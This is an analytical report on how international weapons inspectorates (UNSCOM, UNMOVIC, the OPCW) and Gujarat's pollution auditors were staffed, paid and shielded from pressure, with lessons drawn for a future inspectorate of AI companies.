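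It is hard to say how much of UNSCOM's lost standing was due to spying. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) summarizes the Council's debate a year later on UNSCOM's replacement. China's ambassador called UNSCOM "infamous" and said that under Butler it had misled the Council, brought chemical agents into Baghdad without permission, and withdrawn its staff from Iraq without consulting the Council. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, complained about Butler's report and about American and British action outside the Council. Malaysia's ambassador said UNSCOM would still be at work if not for Butler's report, which he believed had triggered the bombing. In the UN's summary, none of the three mentioned eavesdropping.

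They may have had it in mind, but they complained about the chairman's conduct, which a rule against lent inspectors would not have changed.

### The Amorim panel and Resolution 1284

In January 1999 the Council had asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead a panel on how inspections might resume. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel was therefore made up largely of insiders, and its staffing proposals were cautious.

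The panel's report, attached to Amorim's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), recommended that the UN limit its use of "cost-free" personnel and directly employ more inspectors "wherever operationally possible". Those appointed for a year or more would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from governments, much as the IAEA's Statute does for its staff. The panel also wanted more systematic training, including in Iraqi sensitivities, and a roster of specialists inspectors could call on. Governments would pass intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return.

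The panel asked for a "renovated UNSCOM" with "a clear United Nations identity", but conceded that it had not considered the staffing implications at length. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, interpreted the plan as an attempt to appeal to both camps in the Security Council by offering the United States and Britain intrusive inspections, and China, France and Russia a chance to move on from UNSCOM.

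The Security Council went further and abolished UNSCOM through *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, adopted on 17 December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution created UNMOVIC, applied Article 100 to its staff and told it to recruit from "the broadest possible geographical base". Iraq would pay the full costs, which the UN took from Iraqi oil revenue. The resolution also created a College of Commissioners, outside experts who would advise the chairman on policy and on his reports to the Council. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the emphasis was now on supervising the chairman instead of controlling Iraq.

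Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000. Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that he promised to eventually end the practice of "borrowing" experts from governments. He made the panel's preference for UN employees nearly a rule. Under UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), the UN would pay the staff, and UNMOVIC could use cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. The Council approved the plan within a week.

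The plan was just as strict about intelligence. Only the chairman and one office would receive the intelligence that governments supplied, and the head of that office would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Information would flow one way, from governments to UNMOVIC, except that UNMOVIC could talk to its sources to clarify what they had sent and to indicate what it would find useful. That exception is hard to avoid, but it can reveal a little of what the inspectors know, for example when they tell a government which factory they want photographs of.

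### Were the new inspectors good enough?

About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the time Blix submitted his plan. The rest could apply for the new jobs in open competition, and UNMOVIC eventually kept around a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Some former UNSCOM inspectors objected that the UN had given up weapons expertise to get a wide spread of nationalities, and that newcomers would not recognise Iraqi tricks that experienced inspectors knew. According to the Washington Institute, some Council members wanted experienced arms-control staff kept out to placate Iraq, and Blix resisted them. As inspections resumed in November 2002, The Washington Post reported that a munitions specialist on the staff had no specialised science degree. Blix replied that the man was well qualified and kept him.

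UNMOVIC responded mainly with training. Every inspector took a course of several weeks on weapons technology, sampling, safety and handling hostile situations. UNMOVIC had plenty of time for this because Iraq refused to admit inspectors for its first two and a half years. UNMOVIC also argued that people from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and a different point of view, which could temper a team's judgement. A mixed team also made it harder for Iraq to accuse every inspector of working for Washington.

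A course can teach inspectors how to take a sample, but it is less likely to give them the instincts of someone who has run a nerve-agent plant, as UNMOVIC's own staff admitted. Few people had produced chemical or biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons, and they lived in a handful of countries. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC both struggled to recruit them. UNMOVIC also planned to rotate experienced staff between field inspections and analysis in New York, but the two divisions ended up competing for the same people.

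UNMOVIC's roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries helped. They kept their ordinary jobs and received short UN contracts when UNMOVIC needed them. This arrangement would suit AI inspection, because good engineers rarely want to leave the field for years and lose touch with it. But it brings back some of the trouble with secondment, because the specialists return to their usual employers after a few weeks. If the employer is a government laboratory or an AI company, being paid by the UN for a month may not change a specialist's loyalties much.

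### What was left to find

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, when its inspectors left just before the American-led invasion. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They also concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 km, and supervised the destruction of about 70 before they left. The IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

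In February 2003 Blix told the Council that it should not assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but that it could not rule them out either. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without witnesses or proper records, so neither inspectorate could match the weapons Iraq had made against those it had destroyed. UNSCOM, for example, had still been looking for evidence about 550 shells filled with mustard gas.

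After the invasion the United States sent its own search team of more than a thousand people, the Iraq Survey Group. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who had also sat on Amorim's panel, led the group when it published its final report in 2004. The group found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear weapons programme that year. It found no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996. But it found that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive his programmes once sanctions ended, and that Iraq had been working on missiles that exceeded the limit.

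This agreement with UNMOVIC is convincing because the group worked for governments that had gone to war expecting to find weapons. It could also question captured officials and search government archives without Iraqi minders.

UNMOVIC's findings are weaker evidence of how skilled its inspectors were. A much weaker team would also have found no stockpiles, because there were none. The missile finding took technical judgement, but Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 and reported test flights beyond the range limit, so the inspectors did not have to discover the missile. Nobody knows whether UNMOVIC would have caught a hidden biological programme like the one UNSCOM uncovered.

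The group's findings also make UNSCOM look better than it did in 1999. Iraq had done most of its disarming by the mid-1990s, partly under UNSCOM's supervision and partly in secret while UNSCOM was searching. The inspectors remained suspicious after most of the weapons were gone, with good reason, because Iraq had lied to them for years.

Neither borrowing inspectors from governments nor hiring them through the UN helped with Iraq's missing records. UNMOVIC called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Under either staffing method, AI inspectors would face the same problem if a company scrapped 5,000 AI chips without a witness.

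### How much was due to staffing

Almost everything else that might affect an inspection changed along with the employment contracts.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed most inspectors | Their own governments | The UN |
| Training before work in Iraq | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly lent until 1996 | Mostly bought |
| Time in Iraq | More than seven years | Less than four months |
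| Knowledge inherited | None of its own | UNSCOM's archives and about a third of its experienced staff |
| Weapons to find | Large stocks and a hidden biological programme | No stockpiles, but missiles over the limit |
| Military pressure on Iraq | Sanctions and occasional air strikes | An invasion force gathering nearby |

Access is the clearest example of how hard it is to isolate the effect of the UN contracts. Iraq repeatedly blocked UNSCOM from sensitive sites, while UNMOVIC generally got in promptly. But Iraq admitted UNMOVIC only after the United States had threatened war, and American forces were assembling in the Gulf in the following months. Iraq also had less to hide than it did under UNSCOM. Either the military threat or having less to hide would be enough to explain the better access.

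In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too, even though they were on UN contracts. Fewer people may have believed him this time. France, Russia and China, which had all abstained when the Council created UNMOVIC, now argued for giving it more time. But they also opposed the war, and would probably have defended any inspectorate whose work could delay it.

UNSCOM's own history is better evidence about lending than a comparison with UNMOVIC. The quality of the people governments sent declined over the years, and teams lost knowledge when governments took their experts home. Both problems follow from the lender's control over the inspector. The main account comes from UNMOVIC, which had an interest in defending its own model. But in the same account, UNMOVIC credits UNSCOM for its early experts and quick start, and warns that many of the lessons may not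 apply to other inspection regimes.

Speed is the best argument for lending. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq about two months after the Security Council created it. UNMOVIC took several months to get a chairman and an approved plan, then trained its staff during a long delay that it had not chosen. If states agreed during a crisis to limit AI training, they might have to borrow inspectors first and replace them with permanent staff later. UNSCOM kept borrowing experts even after it had oil money, which suggests that states should set a date for the replacement at the start.

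Independence from governments also did not make a powerful government accept UNMOVIC's findings. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had met most of the objections that Russia and China had raised against UNSCOM, but the United States invaded Iraq without waiting for the inspections to finish. It then relied on its own search team and, according to the Acronym Institute, refused to discuss a permanent UN inspection body until that team was done. UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq. As its last dozen staff wound it up, The Herald doubted that countries such as Iran, Syria or North Korea would let in inspectors with such an invasive mandate, since Iraq had done so only under threat of attack.

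## The OPCW, its tenure limit and the removal of its director-general

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, do not make, keep or use chemical weapons. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Like UNMOVIC, the OPCW hires its own inspectors, but it is permanent and does much of its work at ordinary chemical plants owned by private companies. An AI inspectorate that routinely visited companies in many countries would be more like the OPCW than like either Iraq commission.

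### Seven years and out

The OPCW's staffing rules are much the same as the IAEA's, including the ban on taking instructions from governments. Only citizens of member states can be inspectors.

A state can refuse an inspector, but the Convention restricts this more than the IAEA's model agreement does. A state that does not object within 30 days of receiving the list of inspectors has accepted them. It can still object later, but it must give a written reason, and the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot have anyone removed from the team.

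Inspectors' training is long, and parts of it are dangerous. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes courses in Slovakia and Serbia that use real chemical warfare agents, and role-playing exercises in interviewing witnesses. Eleven new inspectors qualified in the year it covers.

Most OPCW staff can serve no more than seven years. The members adopted this limit in July 1999 and described the OPCW as a "non-career organisation". In 2003 they decided that an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year (OPCW, 2003).

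The limit is meant to keep the staff's knowledge current, because inspectors who stay for thirty years may go on relying on what they knew when they joined. It is also meant to prevent an entrenched bureaucracy, because officials who outlast every ambassador become hard for the member states to control. The limit also frees posts for people from other countries. With 100 inspectors and 193 members, at least 93 members have no national among them at any time. An annual turnover of one-seventh opens about 14 posts a year.

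The main drawback of the tenure limit is the loss of experienced inspectors. According to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the end of their tenure in 2023, and 21 of them were team leaders. That total of 35 was about two and a half times the expected number. The timing was bad because the pandemic had left junior inspectors with fewer inspections to learn from. Such a year can occur even if turnover averages one-seventh annually, because people hired together also have to leave together.

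The OPCW's secretariat complains that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of technical specialities. Its staff have an interest in longer contracts, but the member states, which imposed the limit, have also been making exceptions to it since 2003. The first exception was supposed to end in 2009. OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) extended it to 2012 as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future", and OPCW (2011) used the same phrase when extending it to 2016. By then the members had also begun letting former inspectors return, and OPCW (2023) and OPCW (2025) added two more exceptions.

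| First agreed | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Contracts longer than seven years | Expired in 2016, after two extensions |
| 2014 | Former inspectors return for up to three years | A fifth of inspector posts, and only if no other qualified candidate is available |
| 2023 | One-year extensions, up to three years in total | 10 posts at a time |
| 2025 | Former staff return for a second seven years, once only | 20 posts at a time |

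The 2025 exception allows someone to work at the OPCW for fourteen years, normally with a break of at least three years in the middle. The members plan to review it in 2027.

A second objection is that the limit encourages a revolving door, because every inspector will soon need another job, perhaps at a government laboratory or a chemical company. Evidence that this has changed an OPCW report is hard to find. A long career also creates pressure, since an inspector who hopes for promotion has reason to please the head of the organisation. OPCW inspectors can face both pressures, because the director-general may decline to renew their contracts at any time before the seven-year limit.

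The limit may suit AI better than chemical weapons. Chemical inspection changes slowly, so the OPCW gives up experienced people without gaining much new knowledge. In AI, where capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, seven years would cover three to fourteen cycles. But AI inspectors would be much more tempted by the jobs they could take next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and IAEA at $80,000–130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI.

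### The campaign against José Bustani

Term limits and rules against taking instructions did not protect the OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The members appointed him in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, they reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. The United States supported the renewal, but in January 2002 it began trying to remove him.

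*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States blamed Bustani for a financial crisis that had cut inspections to 55% of those planned for the year. The United States also said he had undermined the Executive Council, the committee of 41 member states that supervises the OPCW, and had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that complained to him. It objected, too, that he had offered his inspectors for work in Iraq, which it considered not the OPCW's business. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget in 2001 and that "chronic underfunding" had caused the cuts.

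The most damaging charge came the day before the vote, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, quoted two documents dated 5 April (Mahley, 2002, *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*). In a letter to every foreign minister, Bustani promised not to give the largest contributors special treatment. In a private offer to Washington, he said he would be prepared to replace his Australian deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if this made the conference on his removal unnecessary. Mahley was arguing for Bustani's dismissal, but if he quoted the offer fairly, it badly weakens Bustani's claim to have defended the staff's independence.

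Bustani's supporters believe Iraq was the real reason for his removal. He was trying to persuade Baghdad to join the Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while the Bush administration was building its case that Iraq still had chemical weapons. A 2005 Associated Press investigation, carried by the Sun Journal, interviewed two retired American officials. One was Avis Bohlen, a former deputy to John Bolton, the under-secretary of state in charge of the campaign to remove Bustani. She said the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". But both officials said the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton, and Bohlen's former colleague described real unhappiness with Bustani's management. The Iraq initiative therefore probably reinforced a decision that had other causes.

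### How 48 votes were enough

The United States first put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council in March 2002. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference voted 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani immediately, with 43 abstentions.

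The Conference needed only two-thirds of the states that voted for or against. The motion therefore passed there with the support of 33% of members, after failing in the Council with 41%. Under the Council's rule, the Conference would have needed 97 votes in favour, and only 98 states took part. Governments that disliked the American campaign but did not want to oppose it could abstain, which made dismissal easier by reducing the number of votes it needed.

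Money probably explains many of the abstentions. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. According to the Meselson Archive's *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), an informal, unsigned note, Mahley told the OPCW's American employees that all American funding would stop unless Bustani resigned, and that Washington was ready to "bring the Organization down". The note is second-hand, but it fits the official's account.

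The meeting described in the note would be worrying even if the note exaggerates the threat, because a government was gathering its own nationals on an international staff to explain why their boss had to be removed. According to the note, Mahley told the staff they would probably be the first to lose their jobs in a funding crisis, but that Washington would try to give them a "soft landing" if the OPCW closed. The ban on taking instructions from governments does little to stop staff from hearing what their government wants.

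### What Judgment 2232 did and did not protect

The OPCW's own lawyer had advised members against the dismissal, telling the Council that nobody could remove a director-general in the middle of a term (OPCW, *Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion Presented for Information to the Director-General*, 2002). The Convention provides for appointing a director-general but does not mention dismissing one.

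Bustani took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the director-general was not an ordinary staff member and the decision was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003. It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons.

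The judges then found the dismissal unlawful. The Conference had given only "extremely vague" reasons, and Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an independent body. The judges reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be exposed to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a fair procedure.

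The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million. He did not ask for his job back. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had long since been chosen, and the United States had invaded Iraq. The OPCW had to pay the award, so all its members shared the cost. The United States, which contributed 22% of the budget, would have covered €11,000 of the €50,000.

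The judgment therefore compensated Bustani for lost income but did not return him to office. It may have deterred later attempts, since each of the three directors-general who followed him served two full terms, but there is no way to tell whether governments feared another judgment or had no wish to remove them. To keep a director-general in office, the founders of an AI inspectorate would need rules that apply before a dismissal takes effect. They could list the permitted grounds for dismissal, require the votes of two-thirds of all members, and delay any removal until a tribunal has ruled. These rules would not stop a large contributor from withholding its money.

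### The Douma dispute

The most serious disagreement among OPCW inspectors was about an attack in Syria on 7 April 2018. Dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus that government forces were besieging. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed its facilities a week later. OPCW investigators reached the site on 21 April. Their fact-finding mission could decide whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

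In its interim report in July, the mission said it had found no nerve agent but had found chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site. In March 2019 it concluded in its final report that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. The gas had apparently come from two yellow cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed in a nearby building.

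Two months later, an internal engineering assessment leaked. Its author, Ian Henderson, was an inspector who had helped the mission in Syria. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. Only the government had aircraft, so his conclusion implied that its opponents might have staged the attack.

WikiLeaks published further documents later in 2019. In an email from June 2018, a second inspector complained that managers had misleadingly rewritten the draft interim report. The draft had described the victims' symptoms as inconsistent with chlorine, and the published version left this out. Minutes of a meeting that month showed that toxicologists consulted by the mission had also found the symptoms, which included rapid collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth, inconsistent with chlorine. In another message, a senior official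 ordered staff to remove Henderson's assessment from the OPCW's document registry. These documents are the dissenters' best evidence because they come from inside the organisation and date from the investigation.

The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020, the investigators reported that the two inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. They said that Henderson was not a member of the fact-finding mission and had worked with incomplete information. They also said that the second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, said the inspectors were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The OPCW had rehired both inspectors after an earlier period of service.

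The mission's later work is the best answer to Henderson. Independent engineers in three countries separately analysed the cylinders and the damage, and concluded that both were consistent with a fall from the air. In its final report, the mission conceded part of the dissenters' point about the symptoms. The team had no samples from the dead and no autopsy records, and said it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical.

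In January 2023 a different OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, reported on who was responsible. The OPCW's members had created it in 2018 to examine cases in which the fact-finding mission had already found that a chemical attack in Syria took place or was likely, as The Trench's *OPCW* explains. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom it could name. It examined the theory that rebels had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence for it. Its toxicologists thought a very high concentration of chlorine in an enclosed space could have killed people that quickly. Syria had refused to let the team in, and Russia rejected its legal authority.

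In January 2025, the month after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, medics who had publicly denied the attack in 2018 told AFP that the authorities had pressured them to do so. The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's main conclusion.

The OPCW's handling of the dissent is harder to defend. The inquiry examined whether the two inspectors had leaked documents but did not consider whether they had been right. Critics wanted the OPCW to bring together everyone who had worked on the case and let its scientific advisers hear the objections, but Arias declined to reopen the investigation. One of the critics was Bustani, who in October 2019 had joined a panel that heard evidence from the second inspector. When Russia invited Bustani to address the UN Security Council a year later, Western members voted to stop him from speaking.

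The OPCW had reasons to be cautious, because governments and companies give inspectors confidential information only if they expect it to stay confidential, and Russia and Syria were using the leaks to discredit the whole investigation. But the inspectors had no recognised way to record a technical disagreement where member states could read it. If the final report had included Henderson's assessment next to the three engineers' replies, readers could have compared them in March 2019. Instead, the public first saw the assessment as a suppressed document, which made it look stronger than it was. AI inspectors will probably disagree more often than chemists do, because they have fewer agreed measurements. The founders of an AI inspectorate should therefore decide in advance how a dissenting inspector can publish.

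In July 2026, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria back the rights that the Conference had suspended in April 2021, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention lets any member that suspects another of violating it demand a challenge inspection, a power the IAEA's members lack. This is a short-notice visit to any place on the other state's territory, declared or not. The suspected state cannot refuse, and it may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then negotiate over what they see and, for instance, cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members (three-quarters) vote to do so within 12 hours.

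By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW. The Council's rule strongly favours the accuser, so it cannot explain this. States don't publish their reasons for not requesting one, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but several deterrents are easy to see.

An accuser has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies or satellites have discovered and give the suspect time to move the evidence. If inspectors then find nothing, a guilty state will appear innocent and its accuser will be embarrassed. The Council can even make the accuser pay for the inspection if it judges the request abusive. The suspect can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. No state has ever used the procedure, so the first to do so would risk discrediting it for everyone.

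Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection in Syria with its own vote, but it could have retaliated diplomatically against any state that requested one. The researchers conclude that verification should not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another.

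States have also found less confrontational methods. The OPCW has sent special missions to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine under other arrangements. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples on British soil. The tests confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used, and nobody had to demand entry to a Russian laboratory. But they could not show whether Russia was hiding a stockpile, which is the kind of question challenge inspections are meant to answer.

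The power might deter cheating even if nobody uses it, as some people argue, but a state that has watched every suspicion since 1997 pass without a challenge has little reason to expect one. Many members have also neglected practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. The OPCW continues to train for challenge inspections, and 16 people attended a workshop on them in December 2024.

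## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gives a much clearer answer about who should choose and pay an inspector than a comparison of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, which differed in too many ways to show how much their inspectors' contracts mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided industrial plants into two groups (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In one group, plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked their work. False reports that a plant was within the legal limits were about 80% less common in the second group, and its plants later polluted less.

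### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's audit system began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for letting factories discharge waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy, helped pay for the experiment. The state's High Court responded to the lawsuit by requiring audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to watch and too few staff to inspect them all.

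A private auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Board. The rules were strict on paper. Each team needed four qualified members, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, and hardly anyone checked the work.

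Plants told the researchers that they paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, then about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore charging less than it would have cost them to take all the measurements, so they presumably skipped some.

The auditors' readings for soot and other particles clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. They reported 93% of plants within the limit, and 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When engineers from independent technical colleges measured the same pollutant at the same plants, they found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band.

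Readings can cluster below a limit for innocent reasons, such as plants spending just enough on filters to comply. But then the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, and they didn't. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring anything, even when an accurate reading would have made the client look better.

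The Board thought the audit reports were useless for enforcement, so it gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board was ignoring them, but lost the case.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 633 plants to the reformed or the ordinary audit system, then applied the same eligibility test to both groups and removed plants that did not need an audit. This left 233 plants under the reformed system and 240 under the ordinary one.

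Plants in the reform group had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random, so they could no longer look for a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one. More of the Board's certified audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed, so each firm received plants in proportion to its number of teams.

The researchers paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from money they had raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a modest profit. It was the same whatever the auditor reported.

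The researchers also arranged backchecks on a random 20% of the readings. Engineers from the colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where one would happen. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they were checking. In the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy, although auditors may have expected to lose work if they did badly.

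In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. To put different pollutants on one scale, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged the two. An auditor whose readings were on average 0.2 standard deviations too low for water and 0.4 too low for air would score −0.3. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

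### More honest reports and less pollution

To compare the two groups, the colleges backchecked a sample of plants from each after the last audits of the second year. Auditors had no warning that anyone would check their work at the ordinary plants. The estimates of Duflo and colleagues imply the following shares for all pollutants together.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
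| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The gap between auditors and backchecks therefore fell by 23.4 of its 28.8 points, or 81%. Some auditors in the reform group still cheated. Auditors in that group reported 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

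The reform worked by changing how firms reported, not by bringing in more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked both at reformed plants, where the researchers chose and paid them, and at plants that chose and paid their own auditors. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each of these firms' readings, also suggests they were more honest there, but the difference is not statistically significant. An AI inspectorate with honest inspectors could still get bad reports from them if it let companies choose and pay them.

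The researchers measured pollution itself between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits. They sampled both plants that had filed an audit and plants that had not, because the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file. About 30% of plants in the study filed no report in a given year. The researchers left out plants in a separate experiment with extra government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

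The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and part of the estimated fall comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and they could not distinguish the change in air pollution from zero.

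The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were those furthest above them. The way the Board penalized plants probably explains this. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under a tenth of cases, compared with more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit. Plants cut their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. An AI inspectorate would also need someone to act on its reports, and governments may take more than a year just to refer a finding to the Security Council, as they did with Iran.

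### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together because testing each one separately would have required many more plants. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment or the central fund achieved alone. The 81% figure also comes from the end of the second year, when auditors were earning bonuses for accuracy, so nobody knows how large the fall would have been without the bonuses.

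Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no backchecks can keep the fee and take a bribe as well. Backchecks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

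The bonus probably made auditors more honest. The pollution they reported at reformed plants drifted down during the first year, jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and then started falling again. Reports on the other plants showed no such jump, and the reformed plants had no obvious reason to suddenly become dirtier. But the auditors had also changed, with 18 firms working at the reformed plants in the first year and 27 in the second.

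The evidence on backchecks is weaker, and the researchers call it tentative. In the final season, firms with a recent backcheck reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

People who cite the experiment sometimes attribute the whole result to how the auditors were paid. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes outside audits for AI, reports that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm. It concludes that the audited company should ideally neither select nor pay its auditor. That is good advice, but a treaty that set up a common fund without backchecks would be using a design the experiment didn't test.

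### What Gujarat adopted

When Gujarat adopted the reform, it left out the backchecks. The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent because the court had created the existing system. Random assignment began in January 2015, along with fixed fees that the plants pay. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors have any say.

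By 2019 the Board's officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the Board had taken up only the suggestions "which were practicable" and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. The regulators of two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but changed nothing.

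Cost does not seem a good reason to leave out the backchecks. The researchers estimate the cost of the whole package, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they warn that these estimates rest on strong assumptions. But the regulator would have to fund its share each year, and the benefits would go to people living downstream.

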